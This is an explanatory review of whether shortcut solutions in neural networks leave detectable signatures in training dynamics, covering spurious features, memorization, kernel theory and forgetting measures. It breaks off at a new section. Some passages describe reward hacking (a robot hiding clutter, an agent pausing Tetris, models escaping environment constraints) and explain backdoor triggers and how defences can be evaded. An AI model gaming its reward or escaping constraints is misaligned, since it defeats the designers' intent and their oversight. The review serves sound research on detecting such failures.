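# Do shortcut solutions leave distinctive signatures in learning dynamics?

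## Shortcuts, memorization and what would count as a signature

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the designer wanted the model to learn. A model that relies on it fails when the pattern is absent. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that because some hospitals see more pneumonia than others.

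The classifier's score on the original hospitals did not reveal this, because a high score doesn't show how the model reached it. The problem is not confined to images. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a flawed grader can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark. Developers usually find a shortcut late, when the model fails on a new kind of data. It would be better to find it during training, but that is possible only if the shortcut leaves a recognizable trace in the training process that the intended solution does not. Otherwise, developers have to guess each shortcut in advance and build a test for it.

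### How a network trains

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train an image classifier, developers show it images together with the correct labels. The loss measures how badly the network does on an example, and is higher when the network gives the correct label a lower probability. A loss trajectory is a record of the loss during training, for one example or for a whole dataset.

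The gradient gives, for each parameter, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the step with other examples, many thousands of times. If θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, the rule is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \,\nabla_\theta L(\theta).$$

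A random seed sets the parameters' random initial values and the order of the examples, so runs with different seeds end in different networks. During training, developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, so they can later measure what it could do at each point.

The standard way to check a trained network is to measure its accuracy on held-out data, a random part of the dataset that developers set aside before training. This shows whether the network can handle new examples of the same kind. It cannot expose a shortcut that works throughout the dataset, because the shortcut also works on the held-out part.

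### Three ways to get a coloured digit right

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Suppose someone colours the training images so that every digit has its own colour: the 3s are red, the 7s green, and so on. A network can then reach perfect training accuracy in three quite different ways. It can read the shape, which is the core feature, the pattern the designer wants it to use. It can read the colour. Or it can store the images one by one, like a lookup table, and learn nothing that carries over to the next image. New images pull the three apart, provided that some of them have their colours shuffled:

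| What the network does | Training images | New images, colours still matched | New images, colours shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the shape | right | right | right |
| Reads the colour | right | right | about 1 in 10 right |
| Stores single images | right | about 1 in 10 right | about 1 in 10 right |

The middle column is the ordinary held-out test, which exposes the network that stores images but not the one that relies on colour. Geirhos and colleagues use this difference to define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on held-out data from the same source but fails on data that differ systematically, where the intended rule still works. At least three rules solve their toy problem of telling stars from moons: shape, the number of white pixels, and position in the image. A simple fully connected network learned to use position.

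Real networks are less clear-cut than the cases in the table. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured the digits so that 99% of the training images had the matching colour and 1% did not. They tested on images in which every digit appeared equally often in every colour. Accuracy was 50.34%, against 96.41% for a network trained without the link between colour and digit. With 99.5% of the training images matched, accuracy fell to 35.34%, and with 95% matched it was 77.63%. A network that used only colour would have scored 10% on this test, so these networks had learned something about shape, but much less than the data allowed. Average accuracy can also hide complete failure on some images. On a version with five classes, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports 0% accuracy for the worst combination of colour and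 digit when colour matched the class in 99.5% or 100% of the training images.

Only the designer's purpose makes colour the shortcut and shape the core feature. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) includes this purpose in its formal definition. Some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The survey's example is a dataset of land birds and water birds in which the background indicates the type of bird. If the designer had wanted to classify habitats, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the shortcut.

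When colour and digit match perfectly, a designer who wants the network to learn digits and one who wants it to learn colours would run exactly the same training, with identical images, losses and gradients, but one would call the result a shortcut and the other a success. Measurements of the run therefore cannot by themselves establish that a solution is a shortcut. At best, they can rely on an empirical regularity, for example that the features designers do not want tend to be easier to learn, and their reliability depends on how often that regularity holds.

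### Memorization is something else

The network that stores individual images memorizes them in a narrow sense. Many papers use "memorization" more loosely, for any close fit to the training data, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Memorization in deep learning*. By that definition the colour-reading network memorizes too, so the term doesn't distinguish between the last two rows of the table.

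A stricter definition comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Take a dataset S and one example in it, an image x with the label y. Train many networks on all of S and note how often they classify x correctly. Now delete this one example, train many networks again, and note how often those get it right. The memorization score is the first probability minus the second:

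$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here A is the training procedure, h is a network it produces, and S with the superscript \\i is the dataset without example i. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score is above a fixed value such as 0.5. Networks then get the example right when they have trained on it, but would generally not have learned its label from the rest of the data. In expectation, the average score over a dataset equals the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy.

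If we remove one red 3 from the coloured training set, a colour-reading network still labels it "3" because it was trained on thousands of other red 3s. Its probability of being right is close to 1 with or without the image, so the score is close to 0. The score is also close to 0 for a shape-reading network. Only the lookup table has a high score, about 0.9, because it is right every time with the image and about one time in ten without it. A shortcut that many examples share is therefore not memorization, and Feldman's score for such an example does not distinguish the shortcut from the intended solution.

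Suppose one 3 in a hundred is green, the colour of the 7s. A network that relies on colour will classify a green 3 as a 7 if it was not trained on that image. If the image is in the training set, the network will probably fit it, since large networks can fit almost anything. Feldman cites a training accuracy of over 90% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with completely random labels. The green 3 then has a memorization score close to 1. So one network can use the shortcut for most of its examples and memorize the few that contradict it. The survey on shortcuts attributes this tendency especially to networks with far more parameters than they need.

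Examples can have high memorization scores for many reasons besides the failure of a shortcut. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the scores for whole datasets. Deleting one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so for ImageNet they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and for each image compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. These were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and images that were merely unusual. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for a random set of the same size. Memorization in this sense is often how a network handles rare cases, so a high score doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. The consistency score is closely related but uses only the second of Feldman's two probabilities.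 Feldman and Zhang regard forgetting events, in which a network misclassifies an example it once classified correctly, as not directly related to memorization as they define it.

### When the reward is wrong

In reinforcement learning, the model receives a numerical reward for its behaviour instead of learning from labels, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Designers can seldom specify everything they want, so they reward a stand-in, the proxy reward, and hope that it tracks the true reward, which is success on the intended task. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, imagine a household robot whose objective is to minimize visible clutter. It could do this by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Exploiting a flawed reward in this way is called reward exploitation, or reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues also collect cases in which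 the model broke out of constraints that its training environment was supposed to impose.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. But a proxy that rewarded failure would have the same effect, and hardly anyone would call that hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy (a policy is the rule a model uses to choose its actions). Hacking occurs when optimization breaks this correlation and the true reward is lower than under the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes, and the two are correlated under ordinary human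 driving.

Reward hacking clearly resembles the coloured digits example, and Geirhos and colleagues treat it as a kind of shortcut learning. Their example is an algorithm that paused Tetris to avoid losing. In both cases, a cue goes along with success for a while, the model comes to depend on it, and then the cue stops going along with success.

The two cases differ in what training reinforces when the shortcut and the intended solution diverge. A green 3 is still labelled "3", so every such image counts against the colour rule, and a designer who suspects a shortcut can add more of them. In reward exploitation, the loophole itself earns the reward, so further training reinforces exploiting it. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the problem to a misspecified reward and contrast it with settings where the training data merely cover too few situations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and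 Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes specification gaming, where the reward or the training data give the wrong incentives, from goal misgeneralization, where the model learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations.

Goal misgeneralization is the closer counterpart of the coloured digits. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, even though the reward had been correct throughout training. One remedy is to train more on situations where the two goals diverge, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025)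 do in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They acknowledge that this assumes the reward is reliable in those situations. Work on shortcuts in labelled data shares this assumption, but real reward functions may not meet it.

Nam and colleagues observed that, with labelled images, the examples that contradict the shortcut have a higher loss than the others early in training, so researchers can identify them before the network fits or memorizes them. If the reward favours the loophole wherever the model finds it, there may be no such examples.

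### Four tests for a signature

A signature is a property of training that differs reliably between kinds of solution and that a developer can measure without already knowing which kind the model has learned. A candidate signature has to pass four tests.

1. It separates shortcuts from ordinary easy learning. On coloured digits, the two-layer network in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) learned the colour labels faster than the digit labels. Fast learning alone proves little, though. When Nam and colleagues made colour the target and the digit the unwanted companion, accuracy on images with no link between the two was 99.97%. The easy feature was now the right one.

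2. It appears early, while a developer can still stop the run or change the data. The window may be short: in the same two-layer network, test accuracy was higher for colour than for digits only in the early phase of training. A measurement that responds after the model already depends on the shortcut has little advantage over a good test at the end.

3. A developer can read it without labels for the shortcut. Shuffling the colours exposes a colour-reading network at once, but only someone who already suspects colour will think of doing it. With the stars and moons, a test set with random object sizes defeats a network that counts white pixels and leaves one that relies on position untouched. The same objection applies to any plot that first sorts the training examples into those with the shortcut and those without.

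4. It holds across seeds, models and tasks. Two settings of the parameters can do equally well in training and differ on new data, and Shah and colleagues point out that which of them a run produces depends partly on the random starting values. The type of network matters as well. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, could not have taken the position shortcut that the fully connected network took with the stars and moons. A difference between two curves from one run of one network could be an accident of that run.

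## What theory predicts about which solution is learned first

Learning speed is the most obvious candidate for a signature, since a network can learn a digit's colour before its shape. A two-parameter model is enough to show why an easy feature is learned first, and why we cannot infer from learning order which feature the designer wanted.

### Two features that both work

Suppose every training example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two input numbers. The shortcut equals 3y and the core feature equals y. Each predicts the label perfectly, but the shortcut is three times as strong, as a patch of bright colour might be next to a thin pen stroke. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, so its output is 3y·w_s + y·w_c. With half the squared error as the loss, every example gives the same value:

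$$L=\tfrac12 e^2,\qquad e = 1-3w_s-w_c$$

Here e is the part of the label that the model does not yet account for. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and changes them at each step by

$$\Delta w_s = 3\eta e,\qquad \Delta w_c = \eta e.$$

The shortcut's weight always moves three times as far, so w_s = 3w_c throughout training. The output depends on weight times input, where the factor of 3 counts a second time. The shortcut therefore contributes 9 parts of the output for every 1 from the core feature, which is the ratio of the squared strengths. With a step size of 0.05, each step halves the error:

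| Step | Shortcut's contribution | Core feature's contribution | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.7875 | 0.0875 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The core feature alone would have been sufficient, yet it never contributes more than a tenth of the output. The same error drives both weights, so both stop changing once it reaches zero. If the shortcut later disappears, the output drops to 0.1y, which still has the right sign, but if the shortcut reverses, the output is −0.8y and the model is wrong every time. Strictly speaking, the model doesn't learn either feature first, because the two curves have the same shape and differ only in height.

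### Renaming the features

If the strong feature is instead the one the designer wanted, and the weak one is an accidental watermark, every number in the table stays the same. When the watermark reverses, the output is 0.8y, so the model is right every time. As with the perfectly matched colours and digits, the curves show which feature is easy to learn, but not which one the designer wanted.

Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in only 95% of the examples, while the core feature always does. The data now distinguish the two features, but only because the core feature always matches the label. Only one pair of weights fits every example, with all the weight on the core feature, and gradient descent eventually reaches it. Before then, the shortcut's contribution climbs to about 0.77 and then shrinks, and the model misclassifies the exceptions until training has run roughly eight times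 as long as it took to reach that peak.

With noisy labels, the data again don't determine which feature is the core one. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with red and green digits in two classes, drawn in equal parts from two sources. Overall, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. In one account, shape determines the label with 25% errors, and colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. In the other account, colour determines the label with 15% errors, and shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. When the sources are pooled, both accounts give exactly the same distribution of data. A general theorem shows that for any such dataset there is another process, with a different set of core features, that would have produced it.

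The researchers built both versions and tested on images where the non-core feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. They compared ordinary training with Nam and colleagues' Learning from Failure and with EIIL, which infers the sources from the behaviour of an initial, biased model. They also ran IRM, which is given each example's source and searches for features that predict the label equally well in every source.

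| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, sources given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method that had only images and labels did badly on one version. This failure was not visible in training accuracy, which reached 86.4% on one version and 86.3% on the other under ordinary training. The theorem is about data, but it also applies to training dynamics. A run's only information about the task is its data, so if the data are the same under both accounts, the distribution of every loss curve and gradient is also the same. Lin and colleagues add information, such as the time or place each example was collected, and work out when it is enough to identify the core features.

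### Backdoors and the strongest feature

Backdoor attacks raise the same problem. An attacker adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to a small fraction of the training images and gives them all a chosen label, so that the trained network assigns that label to any image with the trigger. Many defences look for the altered images as outliers. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels, and adding a hat to other images then made the network more likely to predict "cat". A tennis ball works as a trigger in ImageNet without any tampering, because of how the photographs in the tennis ball class look.

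Every defence therefore rests on an assumption, often an unstated one. Some suppose that altered images form a separate cluster inside the network, others that the trigger is small, and an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues add one of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by how much the network's output on images with a feature improves when the training set contains one more such image:

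$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

where g(k) is the average output on held-out images with the feature after training on exactly k others that have it. To estimate it, they trained 100,000 networks for each of eight attacks, on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. In seven attacks, this strength separated altered images from clean ones with a score of at least 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the eighth the score was 60.9. There the attacker had altered 5% of the images, and half of the dataset already contained so many that one more made no difference. With subsets of 30% the score rose to 99.3. Even a dominant feature can look weak if the measurement comes after the network's response to it has levelled off.

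They defend the assumption by arguing that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a detector to favour the planted one. This is persuasive for backdoors, where the attacker's only aim is an effective trigger, but less so for shortcuts, because the strongest feature in a well-made dataset may be the one the designer wants the network to use.

### Simplicity as the added assumption

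Most theory of shortcut learning assumes that networks have a simplicity bias, meaning they tend to learn simple functions rather than complex ones, and that shortcuts tend to be simple. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) derives this bias from data compression. One can transmit a dataset's labels by sending a rule and then the corrections it needs. The best rule minimizes the total length of the message.

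Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the colour rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the colour rule plus its corrections makes a shorter message than the shape rule until the dataset reaches roughly 3,100 examples. Kasetty and colleagues predicted this kind of switch as the dataset grows, and found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved through the same sequence of features as an ideal compressor. They also identified cases where less data is safer because the unreliable cue is the complex one, so simplicity favours the intended solution.

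The prediction assumes that networks learn the features an ideal compressor would use. It describes a switch from one feature to another between runs on datasets of different sizes, so testing it gives little evidence about the order of events within one run. If the shortcut is right on every example, it needs no corrections, and no amount of data produces the switch.

### The neural tangent kernel

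The standard tool for the order of events within a run is the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, it multiplies the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

A large kernel value for two inputs means that a training step on one also changes the output on the other. In the linear example the kernel is 9yy′ + yy′, so the shortcut accounts for nine tenths of the effect that training on one example has on the output for another.

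As a network becomes infinitely wide, its kernel stops changing during training, and the course of learning can be solved exactly. The kernel's values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training set, and training fits each of them independently of the others. If the initial output is zero and the loss is the squared error, the part of the labels y along pattern v_i that the output f has not yet matched shrinks as

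$$\langle v_i,\, y-f\rangle = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i,\, y\rangle$$

so the eigenvalue λ_i sets the speed. The linear example with 5% exceptions has two patterns, with eigenvalues of about 9.83 and 0.17 when averaged over the examples. The faster one is mostly the shortcut, and its error shrinks 56 times as fast.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* extends this to linear networks whose training data fall into clusters. An eigenfunction is the counterpart of an eigenvector when there are very many examples. Directions towards clusters with more examples have larger eigenvalues, so training fits them faster, and the analysis assumes that the shortcut defines the big clusters. These features also keep more influence on the finished model, unless the examples within each cluster are nearly identical, in which case cluster size does not affect the final solution. Moving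 a cluster further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but lowers the feature's weight in the finished model, so the feature that training fits fastest need not be the one the model relies on most.

The observable is called availability. Take a candidate labelling g, for instance +1 for every image with a water background and −1 for the rest. Its availability is

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^{\top}Kg}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

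where the denominator only corrects for the sizes of g and K. A high value means that g lies along the patterns that training fits fast. After 1,000 updates with the usual cross-entropy loss, the shortcut labelling's availability exceeded that of the true labels by 0.098 on coloured digits and 0.020 on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. On Waterbirds, the dataset of land birds and water birds, the difference was 0.015, but the spread over five runs was 0.045.

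Computing availability requires g, and the researchers found their shortcut labellings by hand, from the network's predictions on test images. Availability can therefore be used only to confirm a shortcut that someone already suspects. It also depends on the network's initial weights. On pictures of dogs and cats whose fur colour correlated with the label, a network with random initial weights had higher availability for the colour-based labelling both early and late in training. A network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats, had higher availability for the true labels throughout, and relied on them more.

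Availability can give the wrong ranking when there are several shortcuts at once. The researchers shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from random weights. Most of the training images show land birds, so the network began with another shortcut, calling everything a land bird. The true labels resemble "always land bird" more than the background labelling does, so they had higher availability. Yet the network's test predictions ended up closer to the background labelling.

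### What happens to the loss

A kernel analysis can also make predictions about the loss, which needs no candidate labelling. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, let β_s and β_c stand for the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α for the share of examples where the shortcut agrees with the label. Their condition for simplicity bias is

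$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c.$$

If this condition holds, then for some period at the start of training the expected loss is below log 2 on examples that follow the shortcut and above log 2 on the exceptions. A network that gives both classes equal probability has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, so the loss on the exceptions rises before it falls. In the linear example, the squared strengths, 9 and 1, correspond to β_s and β_c. The shortcut then has to agree with the label in only about 56% of the examples to dominate early in training.

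The theorem applies to a simplified data model and a network with a fixed kernel. It guarantees that the period exists but does not determine how long it lasts. Based on this result, Fazla and Hashemi warn that any measure of an example's difficulty that rises with the loss will mostly reflect whether the example fits the shortcut rather than how hard the core feature is to recognize.

This early split is the theory's best candidate for a signature, since a developer can record the loss of every example without knowing what the shortcut is. But the renaming argument still applies. If the strong feature were the intended one and the exceptions were labelling errors, the loss on the exceptions would rise above log 2 in the same way, and a developer who gave them extra weight would be training the network on mistakes.

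### A shortcut that holds back the core feature

A network with a fixed kernel only reweights the features it had at the start, but real networks also develop new ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network that does this. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone is correlated with the label, so the network has to learn how they combine. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share λ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

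In the proof, training begins with a very brief phase in which each neuron's outgoing weight takes the same sign as its incoming weight from the shortcut. The two weights then make each other grow, and the shortcut component increases exponentially. The XOR component also grows by a constant factor per step, but its additional push at each step is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this second phase, the network's answer on a typical input is the third number.

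With most of the training time still to come, the network already gets the ordinary examples right by a wide margin, so their gradients become tiny and the shortcut's growth slows. The error also shrinks in the linear model, but the effect is harsher here because the signal for learning XOR weakens exponentially as the margins grow. For large d, after about as many examples as would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. Qiu and colleagues had already seen in experiments that easier shortcuts delay learning of the core feature.

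The theorem needs large batches of fresh examples, small initial weights and, above all, a share of exceptions that falls towards zero faster than 1/log d. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation. In simulations with d = 100 and enough exceptions, the shortcut component grew, shrank again and never quite vanished, while several other neurons began to pick up XOR around step 500. In the simplified model, the XOR component grows at the rate

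$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

which is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%. Removing nine tenths of the exceptions thus slows the recovery more than fourfold.

The theorem predicts an observable difference in margins, which are large and positive for the ordinary examples and equally large but negative for the exceptions. To plot the two groups separately, a developer must already know which examples are exceptions. The phases also limit how early a check can be useful. Just Train Twice trains one network, collects its errors and gives them more weight in a second run, so it relies on those errors being mostly exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this may not be true before the end of the second phase.

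### Noise and batch size

A developer who cannot observe the shortcut directly might still change the training procedure and observe the effect. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, suggest varying the batch size. They model each training example as a player with two strategies. Its gradient can mainly train either a part of the network that handles the core feature or a part that handles the shortcut. The payoff is the drop in that example's own loss. In each round, more players adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, and a few switch at random.

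There are two stable outcomes, one where every player uses the core strategy and one where every player uses the shortcut. Once the shortcut part has had enough training, the core strategy has the higher payoff if all players adopt it, but the shortcut is safer in a mixed population. When each step uses the whole dataset, every player faces that mixed population, and in the long run they all settle on the shortcut. In a random batch of one, a player meets only its own strategy, so the core strategy gives it the higher payoff. Under the model's conditions, training with small random batches ends with every player using the core strategy.

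In a continuous version of the model, optimization noise, such as that from small batches, reduces the shortcut part's final advantage. Data noise increases that advantage if the noise is strong enough and the shortcut starts far enough ahead, because the network lowers its loss by memorizing noise and learns less from the true features. In one simulation where the shortcut started well ahead, the core part eventually overtook it when data noise was set to 0.3 but not when it was set to 0.8.

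Li and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits. Full-batch training and training in batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy. The gradients of individual examples ended up grouped by colour with full-batch training and by digit with small batches. Accuracy on held-out images was 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with small batches. Colour still helps on those images, so the grouping of the gradients is better evidence than the accuracy, but seeing it requires knowing the colours.

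The model also assumes much of what we want to explain, including separate core and shortcut parts that already exist early in training. One small test supports the separation, finding that three of the 32 neurons in a final layer encoded the digit and one encoded the colour. The XOR theorem also concerns training in batches, but there the shortcut is learned first. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the theorem's batches are large enough to leave little sampling noise. However, they differ in so many other assumptions that neither can be used to check the other.

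## Loss trajectories and forgetting in image classification

The theory predicts that examples that contradict a shortcut will have high loss early in training. A developer can check for this by recording each image's loss during training, or just whether the network classifies it correctly. Researchers have collected such records for years, mostly to find labelling errors or images unnecessary for training. The records are fairly good evidence of which images are difficult for a network, but a shortcut mainly makes images easy for the wrong reason.

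### Learning and forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, defined learning and forgetting events for training examples. A learning event occurs when the network goes from misclassifying an example to classifying it correctly, and a forgetting event is the reverse. If five successive checks of an image give wrong, right, right, wrong, right, the image has learning events at the second and fifth checks and a forgetting event at the fourth.

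Toneva and colleagues call an example unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. An image with the record wrong, right, right, right, right qualifies. So does one with the record wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong, right, which the network learned too late to forget. An image that the network never learns has no forgetting events either, so they ranked such images as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often.

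A network can forget an example at any update, so an exact count would require checking the whole dataset after every update. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With batches of 100, each pass through the data, called an epoch, takes 500 updates, so an exact count would add 500 full passes to each epoch. Toneva and colleagues instead check an image only when it appears in a batch, because training already computes the network's output for it at that point. They miss cases where the network forgets an image and relearns it between two appearances, so their count is a lower bound.

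### What networks forget

They counted forgetting events on MNIST, on a version of MNIST with the pixels of every image rearranged in the same random way, and on CIFAR-10. They used a small convolutional network (0.8% test error) for the digits and a ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network (3.99% test error), for CIFAR-10. They then removed images from the training set, starting with the least forgotten, and trained new networks on the rest.

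| Dataset | Images unforgettable in all five runs | Share of training set | Share removable without lower test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55,012 | 91.7% | 80% |
| Rearranged MNIST | 45,181 | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,628 | 31.3% | 30% |

Removing images at random lowered accuracy quickly. When the researchers removed CIFAR-10 images in blocks of 5,000, accuracy generally fell more for blocks of images that the network had forgotten more often. The trend reversed for the most forgotten images, some of which seemed to hurt accuracy more than they helped it.

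The forgetting counts agreed well between runs, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.892 over ten seeds. To check how much forgetting could happen by chance, the researchers made a copy of the untrained network. At every step, they shuffled the real network's gradient and applied it to the copy, so that the copy took steps of a realistic size in random directions. The copy forgot each image at most twice, and usually less than once on average, so chance alone would not explain the images that the real network forgot many times. This control is imperfect because a network that takes random steps presumably classifies few images correctly and so has little to forget.

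In another test, they randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels. The most forgotten images had changed labels, and none of the relabelled images was unforgettable. The network forgot the same images much less often when they had their original labels. But adding heavy pixel noise to 20% of the images had a similar effect, so a high forgetting count shows that something about an image is unusual but not what. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the 36 most forgotten images all appeared more than once under different labels, such as a picture labelled both "girl" and "baby".

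### Forgetting during a second round of training

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, tried to separate the reasons why an image is difficult. They divide the training set at random into two halves. The network trains on one half until it gets every image right, then continues on the other half alone, while the researchers keep testing it on the images it no longer sees. The second-split forgetting time of image i is the epoch from which the network always gets it wrong:

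$$\text{ssft}_i=\min\{\,t^* : \hat y_i^{\,t}\neq y_i \ \text{ for all } t\ge t^*\,\}$$

Here y is the image's label and ŷ is the network's prediction after t epochs on the other half. If the network gets an image wrong after epoch 3, right after epoch 4 and wrong from epoch 5 on, the forgetting time is 5. The researchers also record a learning time, the epoch in the original round of training from which the network always gets the image right.

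They distinguish between mislabelled images, rare images (whose group has only a few members in the dataset) and complex images (whose group takes more data or a more complicated rule to learn). To study labelling errors, they changed 10% of the labels in both halves of CIFAR-10. The network learned many of these images at the same time as correctly labelled ones but forgot them much sooner.

To test complexity, they mixed handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and again changed some labels. The network learned many of the photographs as slowly as the mislabelled images, but it forgot correctly labelled photographs no faster than digits. To test rarity, they merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones, each with subclasses ranging from 500 images down to about 30. Subclass size strongly affected learning time but hardly affected forgetting time. An image that the network learns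 late is therefore probably mislabelled if the network forgets it quickly, and more likely to be rare or complex if the network retains it.

The next table shows how well three measures find the mislabelled images. Each number is the probability that the measure ranks a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Number of forgetting events | Learning time | Second-split forgetting time |
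|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.377 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.580 | 0.740 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.865 |

Forgetting counts are surprisingly poor at identifying mislabelled images. On MNIST and CIFAR-100, the network forgot mislabelled images less often than correctly labelled ones, which seems to contradict the earlier result. Maini and colleagues suggest that networks often learn mislabelled images so late that few forgetting events can follow. Toneva and colleagues also trained for longer and ranked never-learned images as the most forgotten, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, an image with a low count may be very easy or very hard to learn.

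Other measures sometimes identified labelling errors better than second-split forgetting did. On CIFAR-100, counting the epochs in which the network classified an image correctly during the original training round scored 0.899, and on CIFAR-10, the network's accumulated confidence in the given label scored 0.947. A developer can therefore get much of the same information about labelling errors without a second round.

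Maini and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear model. Training on the other half of the data adds a weighted sum of its examples to the model's weights, so an old example's output changes according to how much it overlaps with the new ones. Suppose a mislabelled example comes from a common group. The new data contain many members of that group with the correct label, and each of them moves the output away from the wrong one. A rare example's group does not occur in the new data, so it overlaps with them only through noise. An example's margin is its output multiplied by its label, and is positive as long as the model still gets it right. If the original round lasted T epochs, the margins are roughly

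$$a_{\text{mislabelled}}\approx \log T - k\mu^2 B+\text{noise},\qquad a_{\text{rare}}\approx \log T+\text{noise}$$

where kμ² is the squared length of the pattern that members of the common group share, and B is the total weight that the new training has placed on members of that group. As B grows, the mislabelled example's margin turns negative while the rare example's is still positive. The noise grows too, and after unlimited training the model's answer on the rare example is no better than a coin toss. Complex examples stay right because the new data include correctly labelled examples with the same pattern.

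The speed of forgetting therefore reflects how strongly the rest of the data contradict an example, and a wrong label is only one possible cause. In a simulation where the mislabelled examples came from rare groups, the network forgot them about as slowly as correctly labelled rare examples, because nothing in the new data contradicted them.

The method is sensitive to step size. The network retains almost everything if the step size is very small and may lose everything if it is very large. More importantly for detecting shortcuts during training, forgetting times are available only after the network has fitted every image in the original half. By then, it may have relied on a shortcut for a long time.

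### Comparing whole loss curves

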